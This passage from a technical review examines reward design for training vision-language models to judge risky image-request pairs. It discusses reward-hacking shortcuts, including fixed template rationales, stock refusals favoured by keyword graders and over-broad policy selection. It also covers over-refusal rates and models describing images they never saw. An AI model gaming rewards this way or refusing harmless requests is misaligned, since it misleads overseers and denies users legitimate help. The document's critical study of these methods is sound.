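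The single labels also affect the update when every rollout in a group is correct about the pair. Suppose all eight rollouts label the metal bowl's pair unsafe and refuse, but two of them get both single labels wrong. Those two receive a reward of 0.75 while the other six receive 1.0, which gives the two an advantage of −1.73. Late in training, when most groups look like this, the single labels almost entirely determine the direction of the update. This is fine if the labels are right, but some are debatable. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether a picture of metal inside a microwave is safe by itself, even if both understand the hazard.

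If every joint label in a group is wrong, the whole group scores 0 and provides no signal, so the labels don't help with prompts that the model always misjudges.

### What the prose between the labels earns

One rationale for the metal bowl describes the bowl, notes that metal can spark in a microwave, and labels the image safe, the text safe and the combination unsafe. Another reads "The image shows a scene. The request needs careful thought" and gives the same three labels. Both rollouts end in a refusal and earn a reward of 1.0, so GRPO gives them the same advantage.

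A model can therefore earn full marks with a fixed text, as long as the labels inside it change with the case. *HoliSafe* has five patterns, so five texts would be enough. The model would still have to tell the metal bowl from the ceramic one to choose the right text, so full marks show that it classified the pair correctly, but not that it did so for the right reason. A model that had learned to label shiny objects as dangerous would score as well as one that had learned about sparks, except on cases such as a shiny ceramic bowl.

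Labels make a high score by luck less likely. A model that guesses only its verdict is right half the time, while one that independently guesses three labels and an action gets all four right one time in sixteen. This advantage shrinks if the model repeats a fixed pattern instead. A model that always writes "safe, safe, unsafe" and then refuses earns 1.0 on every pair with that pattern and at least 0.75 on every other unsafe pair, so only the safe pairs in the data discourage this strategy.

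Rewarding the labels can still improve the prose indirectly. GRPO raises or lowers the probability of a whole rollout. If noticing the metal makes the model more likely to write "unsafe", rollouts in which it notices the metal will get higher rewards on average, and the update will make noticing it more likely. This is the strongest argument for intermediate labels, but it holds only if the labels depend on the sentences before them.

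The keyword test, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains words such as "sorry" or "unsafe", affects the reply in a similar way. Consider two sensible replies:

- For the metal bowl: "Metal sparks in a microwave. Move the food to a ceramic bowl first." This has none of those words, so the program would probably count it as compliance and cut the reward to 0.5. A bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" earns 1.0.
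- For the ceramic bowl: "Two minutes should do it, but a metal bowl would be unsafe." The program would count this as a refusal, and it also earns 0.5.

In both cases the more useful reply loses half its reward. Training on this test should push the model towards stock refusals for unsafe pairs and away from warnings for safe ones.

### Results against the baselines

Rong and colleagues trained the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking and compared them with three other methods. The first fine-tunes the model on VLGuard, and the second, Think-in-Safety, fine-tunes it on written safety reasoning. The third, ECSO, involves no training. When a reply looks unsafe, it converts the image into a text description so that the model can use the safety behavior it learned from text.

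GPT-4o-mini graded each reply for safety from 0 to 10, and Rong and colleagues rescaled the grades to 100. The jailbreak score averages FigStep, the VLGuard test set and MM-SafetyBench, which pairs templated harmful requests with synthetic images. These are the results for the 8B model:

| Method | Jailbreak average | SIUO | Harmless requests refused (MOSSBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 89.28 | 86.52 | 21.00% |
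| ECSO | 95.68 | 89.34 | 26.33% |
| VLGuard fine-tuning | 97.01 | 90.47 | 95.00% |
| Think-in-Safety | 97.69 | 88.80 | 64.00% |
| SafeGRPO | 99.02 | 94.31 | 20.00% |

The 4B model shows the same pattern. SafeGRPO raised the model's jailbreak average from 90.60 to 99.21 and its SIUO score from 89.88 to 93.85, and lowered its refusal rate on harmless requests from 27.00% to 24.33%. Think-in-Safety reached 97.88 and 91.31 on the same two measures but refused 68.67% of the harmless requests.

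SafeGRPO stands out because it raised already high safety scores without making the model refuse more. Jailbreak scores alone are not very informative, since VLGuard fine-tuning scored 97.01 while refusing nearly everything. Refusals on the 300 MOSSBench requests fell from 63 to 60 for the 8B model and from 81 to 73 for the 4B model, which is too small a change to claim that SafeGRPO reduced over-refusal.

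The MOSSBench measure also slightly favors this reward. Its instructions tell the judge to count phrases such as "I'm sorry" as signs of refusal, and any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however poor. A model that has learned to keep "sorry" out of its replies to harmless requests will therefore score better on this test even if it is no more helpful. The models did keep their general visual skill, with average scores across five tests rising from 76.27 to 78.10 for the 4B model and from 77.98 to 78.75 for the 8B model.

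The comparison with the two fine-tuning baselines may overstate SafeGRPO's advantage. VLGuard fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's general average from 77.98 to 16.94, and Think-in-Safety reduced it to 52.02, so both substantially harmed the model's general ability. They also used different training data from SafeGRPO. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes the weaknesses of such fine-tuning mainly to the mix of inputs and to how the example answers were written. VLGuard contains about twice as many unsafe examples as harmless ones. Some of the gap in over-refusal may therefore come from the data rather than from rewarding labels. ECSO is a better baseline because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and SafeGRPO beat it on all three measures at 8B.

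Rong and colleagues also show two replies in full. In a FigStep example, someone asks for a tool that predicts people's income from their online profiles. The 8B model gives the steps before SafeGRPO training, but afterward it refuses and explains the privacy and discrimination risks. That rationale is specific to the case. However, two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, and the model already wrote long, specific reasoning before the training.

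All of these measures grade the reply, not the labels. A direct test of the label reward would measure how often the trained model's three labels are right on new pairs, especially on scenes like the two bowls, where the request stays the same and the picture changes. The five safety benchmarks do not include such paired scenes.

### What the ablation separates

Rong and colleagues trained the 8B model once with only the tag reward and once with only the behaviour reward. Both versions scored noticeably lower on every safety benchmark than the model trained with the full reward. They conclude that the tags teach the model to perceive risk and the behaviour reward teaches it to act consistently.

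This is evidence that scoring the labels improves the replies, at least by the safety grade. It is weaker evidence that the separate image and text labels help, because the tag reward also includes the joint label, which is nearly the same as the verdict. There is no variant that scores only the joint label and the reply, which would have shown what the image and text labels add.

Rong and colleagues discuss the ablation in terms of safety scores and give no MOSSBench refusal rates for the separate variants. This is a serious gap because a variant can raise its safety score by refusing too often, and the score cannot distinguish this from good judgement. The tag reward may well contribute mainly by keeping over-refusal down, since a model has to label harmless pairs safe to earn any reward on them. The behaviour reward may also do this by itself.

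The ablation also lacks a model that gets the five-step prompt and no training. Palaskar and colleagues ran something close to this test. They told several models to assess the image, then the text, then the combination, and then to classify the pair. These are the F1 scores for sorting pairs into the three grades:

| Model | F1, ordinary prompt | F1, stepwise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 54.4 |
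| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 65.3 | 64.3 |

The weaker models gained 8.6 and 9.1 points from the prompt alone, while the stronger ones showed no meaningful gain. Qwen2.5-VL 7B is the closest in size to the models that Rong and colleagues trained, which suggests that the prompt could account for part of SafeGRPO's gain. However, Rong and colleagues started from models that already reason at length without being told to, and the one reasoning model in this comparison, Gemini 2.5, did slightly worse with the stepwise prompt. Testing whether the prompt explains part of the gain would not require a training run.

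### A retraining with smaller gains

In *SafeCap*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with SafeGRPO on SafeTag-VL-3K for 200 steps and compared it with their own method on the same data. They started from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has no instruction tuning. Their safety score averages five benchmarks, including FigStep, MSSBench and VLSBench, and their vision score averages six tests of general visual skill. Each model answered either directly or after writing a caption of the image.

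| Model | Safety, direct | Safety, caption first | Vision, direct | Vision, caption first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.31 | 40.43 | 53.34 | 53.13 |
| SafeGRPO | 44.98 | 41.27 | 52.11 | 50.56 |
| SafeCap | 46.86 | 55.06 | 49.19 | 51.34 |

SafeGRPO improved scores by 6.67 points when the model answered directly and by 0.84 when it wrote a caption first, but its final scores were far below the near-perfect ones that Rong and colleagues report. The benchmarks and grading differ, so the scores are not comparable. Ma and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, on a starting model poorly suited to SafeGRPO. A format gate gives a model little to learn from until it can produce the layout, and a model without instruction tuning is the least likely to produce a five-step layout on request. Even so, the result suggests that the label reward depends heavily on the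 model already being able to reason in the required form.

SafeCap needs no risk labels. It rewards the caption instead. A judge model scores how much concrete detail the caption gives, and a separate text-only model answers the user's request from the caption alone. The score counts only if that answer and the trained model's answer agree on whether the situation is safe. In the metal bowl example, the caption "a bowl of food in a microwave" would lead the text-only model to give heating instructions, so if the trained model refuses, the caption gets no reward. With "a metal bowl of food in a microwave", both models can identify the danger. The caption therefore has to describe the hazard to be rewarded, whereas a risk label can be correct without such a description.

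The caption doesn't have to be true to earn the reward, because neither the judge nor the text-only model sees the image. A caption that called the ceramic bowl metal would earn the same reward, provided that the trained model refused too. Ma and colleagues monitored the outputs during training and did not see the model systematically inventing details like this.

Removing only the caption reward lowered the safety average by 1.97 points for direct answers and 2.53 for answers after a caption. Removing only the reward for the answer itself lowered it by 5.31 and 6.49.

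## Naming the hazard and the rule it breaks

A correct risk label shows that the picture and the request are dangerous together, but not what the danger is. Some developers therefore also reward the model for describing the danger, which can mean mentioning the dangerous object, explaining why it is dangerous here, naming the category of risk, or citing the rule that applies.

A model can do any of these without the others. Here are five possible replies when the user asks to heat the food and the picture shows the metal bowl:

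| Reply | Object | Explanation | Category | Rule | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is in a metal bowl. Two minutes on high should do it." | yes | no | no | no | dangerous |
| "The metal bowl may spark and start a fire, but two minutes should be fine." | yes | yes | no | no | dangerous |
| "Don't start it. This is a fire hazard." | no | no | yes | no | safe |
| "Don't start it. This breaks the rule on microwave-safe materials." | no | no | no | yes | safe |
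| "Move the food to a ceramic bowl first, because metal can spark in a microwave." | yes | yes | no | no | safe |

The first two replies describe the picture correctly, but a user who followed them could still start a fire. The next two would stop the user, but they apply to any microwave, so the model could have written them without seeing the picture. Only the last reply connects the right advice to something in the picture.

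Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, measured the gap between the accuracy of verdicts and the accuracy of reasons in guard models that classify memes. They split each rationale into small visual facts and had a model check each fact against the image. For rationales whose facts held up, they checked whether the stated reason for the harm matched the dataset's annotation. A guard can flag a meme correctly and still fail this second check, for example by naming the wrong target.

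In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest gains in accuracy came from DeepEyes, a method that lets the model zoom in on the image. On MAMI, a set of memes, it raised accuracy from 69.3% to 82.8%, but the share of visual facts that the image supported fell from 80.6% to 74.1%, and the score for correct reasons fell from 89.4 to 79.1. Verdict accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has named the right hazard.

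### Rewarding a named hazard

Fine-Grained RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) rewards the model mainly for naming the object and explaining the danger. Xu and colleagues give a judge model's rating of the reply a weight of 0.6, and the rest of the reward depends on where the model zooms in.

Each example in their data comes with one or more hazard terms, such as "smudged HNO3 label" for a bottle that may hold nitric acid. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads the user's question, the hazard terms and the reply. It gives 1 if the reply meets two conditions, and 0 otherwise:

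- The reply mentions at least one hazard term or a clear equivalent.
- The reply explains why that hazard creates a risk in this situation.

The judge's prompt includes six worked examples. "It is flammable" fails because it names a property but no consequence. A reply passes if it mentions the flammable symbol and adds that the heater could ignite the contents.

Neither condition concerns the advice. The second reply in the table, which mentions the metal bowl and the fire and then says to go ahead, meets both. The judge might still reject it, since its instructions ask for correct safety reasoning and none of the passing examples recommends the dangerous action. But nothing else in the reward would catch the mistake. The data format has a field that marks each case safe or unsafe, but none of the three reward terms uses it. In SafeGRPO, Rong and colleagues do nearly the reverse, scoring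 the decision but not the prose.

The judge also isn't given the image. Xu and colleagues withheld it so that the reward would measure the consistency of the reasoning, not the judge's ability to interpret images. The hazard terms are a fairly good substitute for the picture. If the user asks about "this bottle" and the reply mentions hydrogen peroxide, the model has probably read the label.

The stand-in is worse at catching false statements. A reply needs only one matching term, so a model could mention a corrosive label, a flammable label and a loose wire, and pass if one of them is on the list. The other two carry no penalty, even if they are not in the picture. Reply length stayed stable during training, which is evidence against long lists of guesses, though three short guesses would hardly change the length.

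The hazard terms may not match the image, because a language model wrote them, along with the question and a description of the scene, before an image generator drew the scene. If the generator left out the smudged label, the terms describe something that isn't in the image, and the judge would reward the vision-language model for claiming to see it. Filtering and manual checks should have removed most such cases.

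### How good the results are

Xu and colleagues built 1,200 examples, 300 in each of four domains, and kept 20% for testing. They compared their method with several alternatives. One is a two-stage prompt, in which the model first lists the hazards in the image and then answers from that list. Another, modelled on SaFeR-VLM, has the model reflect on its first answer and correct it. These are the shares of replies that passed, in percent:

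| Model | Chemical | Home | Industrial | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.14 | 25.00 | 17.86 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two-stage prompt | 58.12 | 46.67 | 42.86 | 50.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reflection | 88.20 | 90.34 | 82.23 | 86.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Fine-Grained RLAIF | 91.42 | 93.00 | 86.71 | 92.50 |
| GPT-o3 | 68.57 | 56.67 | 50.00 | 30.00 |
| GPT-o3, two-stage prompt | 88.57 | 86.66 | 80.35 | 75.00 |

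A gain from 25% to 93% is far too large to be noise, but it is harder to tell what improved. GPT-4o passed a reply only if it identified the hazard and explained the risk. The training judge used nearly the same criterion, so the trained model had been trained to meet it, while the plain models had not even been told to name hazards. When GPT-o3 was prompted to name them, its scores rose by 20 to 45 points without any training.

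In all four published before-and-after examples, one for each domain, the untrained model already advised against the dangerous action. When asked whether a bottle with a faded label could be used to top up a rinsing bottle, it answered no because chemicals need clear labels. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure because the reply didn't identify the hydrogen peroxide. After training, the model named it and suggested distilled water, which is a better answer but the same decision. The untrained model's 25% score on home safety therefore doesn't mean that it gave dangerous advice 75% of the time.

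This test does not measure false alarms. The instructions for generating the chemical examples require a question that sounds harmless but hides a dangerous intent, and the stated design principles extend this to the whole benchmark. A model that found a hazard in every picture would therefore not be penalized. This is a serious omission, given that the models in Lu and colleagues' study flagged between 13% and 55% of harmless household scenes.

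The reflection baseline scores closest to Fine-Grained RLAIF in the table, but its score is hard to interpret because its prompts contain the hazard terms. It starts a correction when the first answer fails a check against those terms. If it had the terms at test time, it was effectively given the answers, and it is impressive that Fine-Grained RLAIF still scored higher. If the terms were used only to build training examples, the comparison is fairer. In either case, a method that works on the text alone reached 82% to 90% with the terms in its prompts.

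The lead over that baseline is also small, and some of the percentages don't match the stated test size. A 20% split of 300 examples leaves 60 test items per domain, so every score should be a multiple of 1.67, but none of the four scores for Fine-Grained RLAIF is. Most of the other scores in the table fit test sets of 70, 60, 56 and 40 items, which suggests an uneven split. Even with those sizes, 93.00, 86.71 and the reflection scores don't match any whole number of correct replies. Each is within a point of a possible value, so typing errors or averages over several runs could explain them. With test sets this small, a lead of 2.7 to 5.6 points is about two replies per domain, which could easily be chance.

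The best support for the scores is a human check, in which one annotator graded 200 replies, 50 per domain, by GPT-4o's criteria and agreed with it 91% of the time. A second judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ranked the methods consistently with GPT-4o. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o applies the criterion as a person would, but not that the criterion is the right one. How much the 91% means also depends on the mix of replies, because if nine in ten deserved to pass, an annotator who approved everything would have done about as well.

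In the ablation by Xu and colleagues, accuracy fell most when they removed the judge's term. This was almost inevitable, because the judge's term rewards nearly the same thing the test measures. The result shows that a model learns to name hazards much better when training rewards it for naming them. The ablation could also have shown something about the model's decisions if the test had scored its advice separately.

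### Citing a rule by number

Lu and colleagues keep a reward for the verdict and add two reward terms for the description of the hazard. Their model, HomeGuard, ends each answer about an unsafe scene with a description of the hazard and the safety principle that the action would violate.

The first term compares descriptions. A small language model (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) turns the model's description and the reference description into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. Similar sentences give a value near 1. The second term is a plain match. The training data assigns each unsafe scene one of 33 numbered principles, and the model scores 1 if it picks the same one. Principle 3 covers the microwave, since it allows only non-metal containers there. The full reward is

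$$r = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{similarity}} + 2\,R_{\text{principle}} + 2\,R_{\text{boxes}},$$

where the last term rewards drawing boxes around the relevant objects.

The reward for the right principle is twice the reward for the right verdict. Lu and colleagues give the principle a high weight because its number either matches or doesn't, and the similarity term a low weight because similarity scores are ambiguous. Their caution about similarity is sensible. "The metal bowl can spark" and "the ceramic bowl can spark" share nearly all their words, so their vectors are likely to be close, but only the first is a good reason not to start the microwave.

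Because the principle has a high weight, training can slightly discourage a correct refusal that cites the wrong principle. Suppose four rollouts for the metal bowl scene differ only in verdict and principle. One flags the scene under principle 3, the correct one. Two flag it under principle 1, which is about flammable items near heat. The fourth calls it safe. Their rewards from the two terms are 3, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. With the verdict reward alone, all three rollouts that flagged the scene would have had an advantage of +0.58.

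That seems right for the metal bowl, because a model that cites flammable items near heat has misread the scene. It is less clearly right where the principles overlap. A full glass near the edge of a desk, beside a laptop, could fall under principle 5 (keep liquids away from electrical appliances) or principle 15 (don't leave liquids where they might tip over). A model that picks the principle the annotation didn't use loses two points for a defensible answer.

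Random guessing matches the principle number about 3% of the time, compared with 50% for a verdict. A model can do better using only the request. Few principles concern microwaves, so the words "heat the food in the microwave" narrow the choice to two or three before the model looks at the image. Lu and colleagues limit this shortcut by pairing unsafe scenes with safe ones that keep the same instruction. If the picture shows the ceramic bowl, a model that cites principle 3 has flagged a harmless scene.

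A correct citation also shows only that the model matched the list. Principle 31 warns against keeping many potted plants in a bedroom at night because they release carbon dioxide, a popular belief with little evidence behind it. The reward would teach the model to cite this principle as firmly as the rule about metal.

In the evaluation, the judge model accepted an explanation only if it gave the same object, in the same state, causing the same kind of harm as the reference. The results on the 512 unsafe scenes and 272 safe ones were as follows, in percent:

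| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged | Hazard explained correctly | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 66.67 | 33.14 | 29.31 |
| The same, with the principles in the prompt | 71.26 | 47.83 | 35.56 |
| HomeGuard-4B | 90.00 | 63.72 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 67.58 | 33.20 | 32.62 |
| HomeGuard-8B | 90.98 | 74.90 | 13.14 |

When the untrained 8B model flagged an unsafe scene, it gave the right reason about half the time, compared with 82% for HomeGuard-8B. Unlike the Fine-Grained RLAIF results, these come with a fall in false alarms, so the model has become better at telling safe scenes from unsafe ones rather than just mentioning danger more often. Some of the gain is specific to this benchmark, which comes from the same pipeline as the training data. The share of correct explanations rose by 42 points here, but by only about 15 and 16 points on two outside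 benchmarks, EARBench and PaSBench.

The second row of the table shows that giving the untrained model the list of principles improved its explanations by almost 15 points but also made it flag more harmless scenes. The list seems to help a model name a danger but not detect whether the danger is present.

Lu and colleagues removed only the box rewards in their ablation, so how much the two naming terms contributed is unknown. The version with no box rewards, which kept both naming terms, flagged 42.35% of the safe scenes, so the naming terms evidently don't keep false alarms down by themselves. Nobody has trained HomeGuard with the boxes but without the principle.

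### Naming a risk that is not on the list

Even a good fixed list of 33 principles leaves gaps. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to notice when none of the listed categories fits and to propose a name for the missing one. The prompt includes a taxonomy of 11 broad categories of harmful content and 28 subcategories, from which they randomly deleted categories during training. The model had to give the index of the correct category if it was still listed, and otherwise name the risk itself.

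An exact match can't score a name that the model invents, so they wrote a synonym bank for each category. For weapons it includes "Firearms and Explosives" and "Deadly Tools and Armaments". A sentence-embedding model measures how similar the proposed name is to each synonym. With $s_{\max}$ for the highest similarity and $s_{\text{mean}}$ for the average, the reward for the name is

$$r_{\text{name}} = \max\left\{\frac{s_{\max} - 0.7}{0.6},\ \frac{s_{\text{mean}} - 0.6}{0.8},\ 0\right\}.$$

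A name that reaches a similarity of 0.85 with its closest synonym and 0.65 on average earns 0.25. A perfect match earns 0.5. The lower threshold on the average lets the model earn partial credit for a roughly correct name before it finds a precise one. The model gets another 0.5 for recognising that no listed category fits, and up to 1 point each for the correct verdicts on the user's query and on the other model's response. A format gate multiplies the whole sum.

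Yu and colleagues tested this by deleting half the categories from seven test sets. Averaged over the seven, the results were:

| Measure | ProGuard-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that no category fits (F1) | 62.3 | 43.0 | 26.4 |
| Naming the missing category (0 to 100) | 21.4 | 1.5 | 13.0 |

ProGuard-7B was better than both commercial models at noticing the missing category on every test set. The larger models tended to force the content into one of the remaining categories. Noticing a missing category is a useful skill, and the test is fair because the correct answer doesn't depend on wording.

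The naming result deserves more caution because ProGuard was trained on the same score used to evaluate it. It had thousands of chances to learn which phrases the embedding model scores highly, and the other models had none. GPT-4o-mini's average of 1.5 probably reflects its phrasing as well as its understanding. Even with its training advantage, ProGuard reached only 21 out of 100, and Gemini beat it on two of the seven sets. Yu and colleagues checked the reward by showing experts pairs of proposed names, and the experts preferred the higher-scoring name more than 80% of the time in every category. But they used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and because every name came from ProGuard, the check can't show whether the reward scores other models' phrasing fairly.

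A category is also the least specific of the four things a rationale can provide. Every picture of a weapon gets the same category name, and the reward doesn't depend on identifying the object. Nor does it score ProGuard's reasoning, which averages about 52 tokens. The model does improve on categories it has trained on. It sorted 76% of unsafe images correctly under its own taxonomy, compared with 33% for GPT-4o-mini. Under the taxonomy of LlavaGuard, another guard model, ProGuard sorted 30% correctly and GPT-4o-mini 43%. But when judging only whether those LlavaGuard images were safe or unsafe, ProGuard and GPT-4o-mini had similar F1 scores, 74.34 and 75.20, so good verdicts didn't require good category names, at least here.

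### Supplying the rule and scoring only the verdict

A developer can also put the rule in the prompt and leave it out of the reward. Piao, Yan and colleagues did this with SafeGuard-VL in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. The model receives an image and a written policy, and it learns through GRPO to say whether the image is safe under that policy. The prompt encourages the model to justify its answer from the policy, but the reward checks the safe or unsafe label and gives no credit for the justification.

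Their test, SafeEditBench, asks whether the model really follows the text. It uses about 60 pairs of images, each made of an unsafe image and an edited copy without the offending part, and five policies from very permissive (L1) to very strict (L5). The supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* explains that Gemini wrote the policies and that none of them appeared in training. They are deliberately odd. Under L1 every image in the set is safe. L5 reads like the law of an imaginary theocracy, and an ordinary couple embracing violates it. The scores are F1, except for L1, where they are accuracy:

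| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 47.46 | 20.59 | 37.36 | 70.87 | 70.34 | 48.68 |
| QwenGuard-7B, supervised training | 16.10 | 13.56 | 32.61 | 66.02 | 52.34 | 32.76 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning | 44.07 | 20.29 | 35.16 | 70.40 | 64.71 | 45.59 |
| The same, trained on edited pairs | 54.24 | 23.08 | 35.90 | 72.58 | 66.17 | 49.43 |

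(The overall figures are Piao and colleagues' own and differ a little from the plain averages of the five columns.)

Piao and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning did much less damage than supervised training on the same data, but it still scored lower than the untrained model on all five policies. Adding edited pairs to the training data raised the overall score to slightly above the untrained model's. The verdict reward did work on more conventional definitions of harm. On UnsafeBench, with OpenAI's content policy in the prompt, the score rose from 41.71 to 62.39.

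The L1 column is the most informative. A model that followed the policy would call every image safe and score 100. Both the untrained model and the model after reinforcement learning flagged more than half of the images. They seem to judge by their own sense of what is harmful and give the policy little weight.

Another experiment trained the model on one policy at a time. Supervised training on L1 produced a model that called everything safe, which scored 100 on L1 and 0 on the other four. Reinforcement learning on L1 barely changed the scores, raising L1 only from 47.46 to 50.00. The model avoided overfitting mostly because it learned little. Tied rewards may partly explain this, if the model called many of the images unsafe in every rollout.

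A reward for citing the rule could plausibly help here. If a model has to cite the clause an image breaks, and there is no such clause under L1, it might not flag the image. This may not work in practice, since the model could also cite an irrelevant clause.

### Does a correct citation improve the decision?

The closest thing to a test comes from guards that read only text. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to judge records of what software agents did. The guard reads short descriptions of the available policies, retrieves the full text of those it considers relevant, and then writes a rationale and a verdict. The reward is the sum of three terms, which cover format, retrieval of the reference policy, and the verdict.

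Averaged over six benchmarks, the full method reached an F1 of 88.15. Without the policy-selection step, it reached 85.83, below the 86.95 the model had after supervised training alone. Selecting a policy therefore helped by about 2.3 points. But this comparison removes the whole step, not only the reward for doing it well, so the gain could come from the model having the relevant requirements available when it decides, which would need no extra reward. More than 40% of the gain also comes from AgentHazard, a benchmark with no safe records, where flagging more records always helps.

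The reward for selection has a loophole as well. The guard can select up to five policies, and it scores 1 if the reference policy is among them. During reinforcement learning, the success rate rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%, while the average number of policies selected per record rose from 1.9 to 3.2. Jiang and colleagues point out that the guard almost never selected the decoys, so it wasn't selecting policies at random. Still, some of the rise in the success rate probably came from selecting more policies.

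When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available policies from 10 to 50, the guard found the reference policy less often (down from about 99.4% of the time to 97.1%), but its average F1 rose from 86.1 to 87.9. The extra context apparently made up for the less accurate citations. They also acknowledge that their rewards don't verify whether the rationale follows from the policy.

None of these experiments varies only the reward for a correct citation. HomeGuard would suit such an experiment because its reward already has a separate weight for the principle and its data already pairs unsafe scenes with safe ones. Retraining it with that weight at 0 instead of 2, and with the same data, prompt and box rewards, would show whether the model still flags the metal bowl but not the ceramic one. If only the principle scores got worse, the reward would have been teaching the model to explain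 decisions it could already make.

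## Locating the hazard in the image

A model can write "the metal bowl may spark" without using the image. Microwaves and metal often appear together in training text, so the phrase is a reasonable guess whenever someone asks to heat food. A statement is grounded when the contents of the image support it, so this warning is grounded if the bowl in the picture is metal but not if it is ceramic. A reward for mentioning the hazard gives the same credit to a model that identified the metal from the image and one that guessed correctly.

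Models often guess like this. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the others confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions that evaluators commonly put in their prompts raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. The invented details included licence plates and brain nodules. Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, again without the X-rays. It beat the leading models and human radiologists on the held-out test, and some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

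*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a model's output alone doesn't reveal whether it used the picture it was given or relied on the text. Asking for a box around the bowl is a better test, because the model has to produce four coordinates that fit the picture and aren't in the request.

### Scoring a box

The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model's box shares with the correct box, divided by the area that the two cover together:

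$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of both boxes combined}}.$$

Suppose a picture is 1,000 units wide and 1,000 high, and the bowl fills a square 200 units on each side near the middle. If the model draws a box of the right size but 50 units too far to the right, the overlap is 150 × 200 = 30,000. The combined area is 40,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 50,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The table shows this and some other boxes the model might draw:

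| Box | IoU | Generalized IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Right size, 50 units too far right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Around the whole microwave (500 × 400) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Around the whole picture | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Around a similar-sized object 100 units to the right | 0 | −0.20 |
| Same size, in the top left corner | 0 | −0.78 |

Plain IoU gives a low score to a huge box, even if it contains the hazard. However, it gives 0 to every box that misses, whether narrowly or by half the picture. If all the rollouts in a group miss, their scores tie and the model learns nothing about which miss was closer. Generalized IoU fixes this by taking the smallest rectangle that encloses both boxes and subtracting the share of it that neither box covers. *MedMO* (2026), which trains a model to find things in medical images, uses a reward that combines generalized IoU with the distance between the boxes' coordinates.

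A high IoU shows only that the model found the right place. A ceramic bowl in the same spot as the metal bowl could have an identical box, so the model still has to recognise the material and draw the right conclusion from it.

### HomeGuard's boxes

Lu and colleagues built HomeGuard around such boxes. They argue that models miss household hazards mainly because they don't know where to look, and less because they reason badly. The model writes its rationale in four steps:

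1. It checks whether the request is malicious in itself ("shatter the window"), and stops there if it is.
2. It finds the objects that the robot has to handle. For each one it writes a name, a box and a state, such as the material or the temperature.
3. It looks for surrounding objects that make the action dangerous, and describes them in the same way.
4. It combines the evidence and decides whether the action is safe.

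In one example, the user asks the robot to pick up a sandwich. HomeGuard boxes the sandwich and its plate as the target, then boxes two raw chicken breasts next to the sandwich and warns about bacteria. The untrained model attended to irrelevant background objects, including photo frames and a television.

The training data, HomeSafe, has 10,257 unsafe scenes and 5,710 safe ones. Lu and colleagues started from real photographs of homes, because image generators tend to produce distorted or unrealistically tidy rooms. For each photograph, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an ordinary request and planned two edits, one that would make the request dangerous and one that would keep it safe. Image-editing models carried out the plans, for example by putting a metal bowl in the microwave in one version and a ceramic bowl in the other. A large VLM discarded images with visible faults or unconvincing hazards.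 Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects from a text description, drew the reference boxes.

Both scenes in a pair share the same request, so the model must look at the image to tell them apart. But there are only 5,710 safe scenes, so at most 56% of the unsafe scenes can have their own safe partner. Every unsafe scene also contains an edit, while the instructions for safe scenes let the planner leave the photograph unedited if it already shows everything the task needs. A model could therefore learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of danger.

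Before reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 examples with the reasoning written out. In *SpatialCORE* (2026), which trains a VLM to answer questions about space, the reward for boxes stayed around zero without supervised fine-tuning, and the model eventually stopped drawing boxes. With fine-tuning first, the model drew boxes in 95% to 100% of its training responses.

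### How much the boxes count

The box term in HomeGuard's reward adds two IoU scores, one for the target and one for the surrounding hazard:

$$2\,R_{\text{boxes}} = 2\,(\text{IoU}_{\text{target}} + \text{IoU}_{\text{hazard}}).$$

Perfect boxes are therefore worth 4 points out of a possible 8.5. The correct verdict is worth 1. Lu and colleagues chose the weight to make the model gather accurate visual evidence before it reaches a conclusion, but it also lets good boxes outweigh a bad decision. Here are three rollouts for the sandwich, leaving out the similarity term, which adds at most 0.5:

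| Rollout | Format | Verdict | Principle | Boxes | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the scene, right principle, rough boxes (IoUs sum to 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | +1.03 |
| Calls the scene safe, excellent boxes (IoUs sum to 1.7) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | +0.32 |
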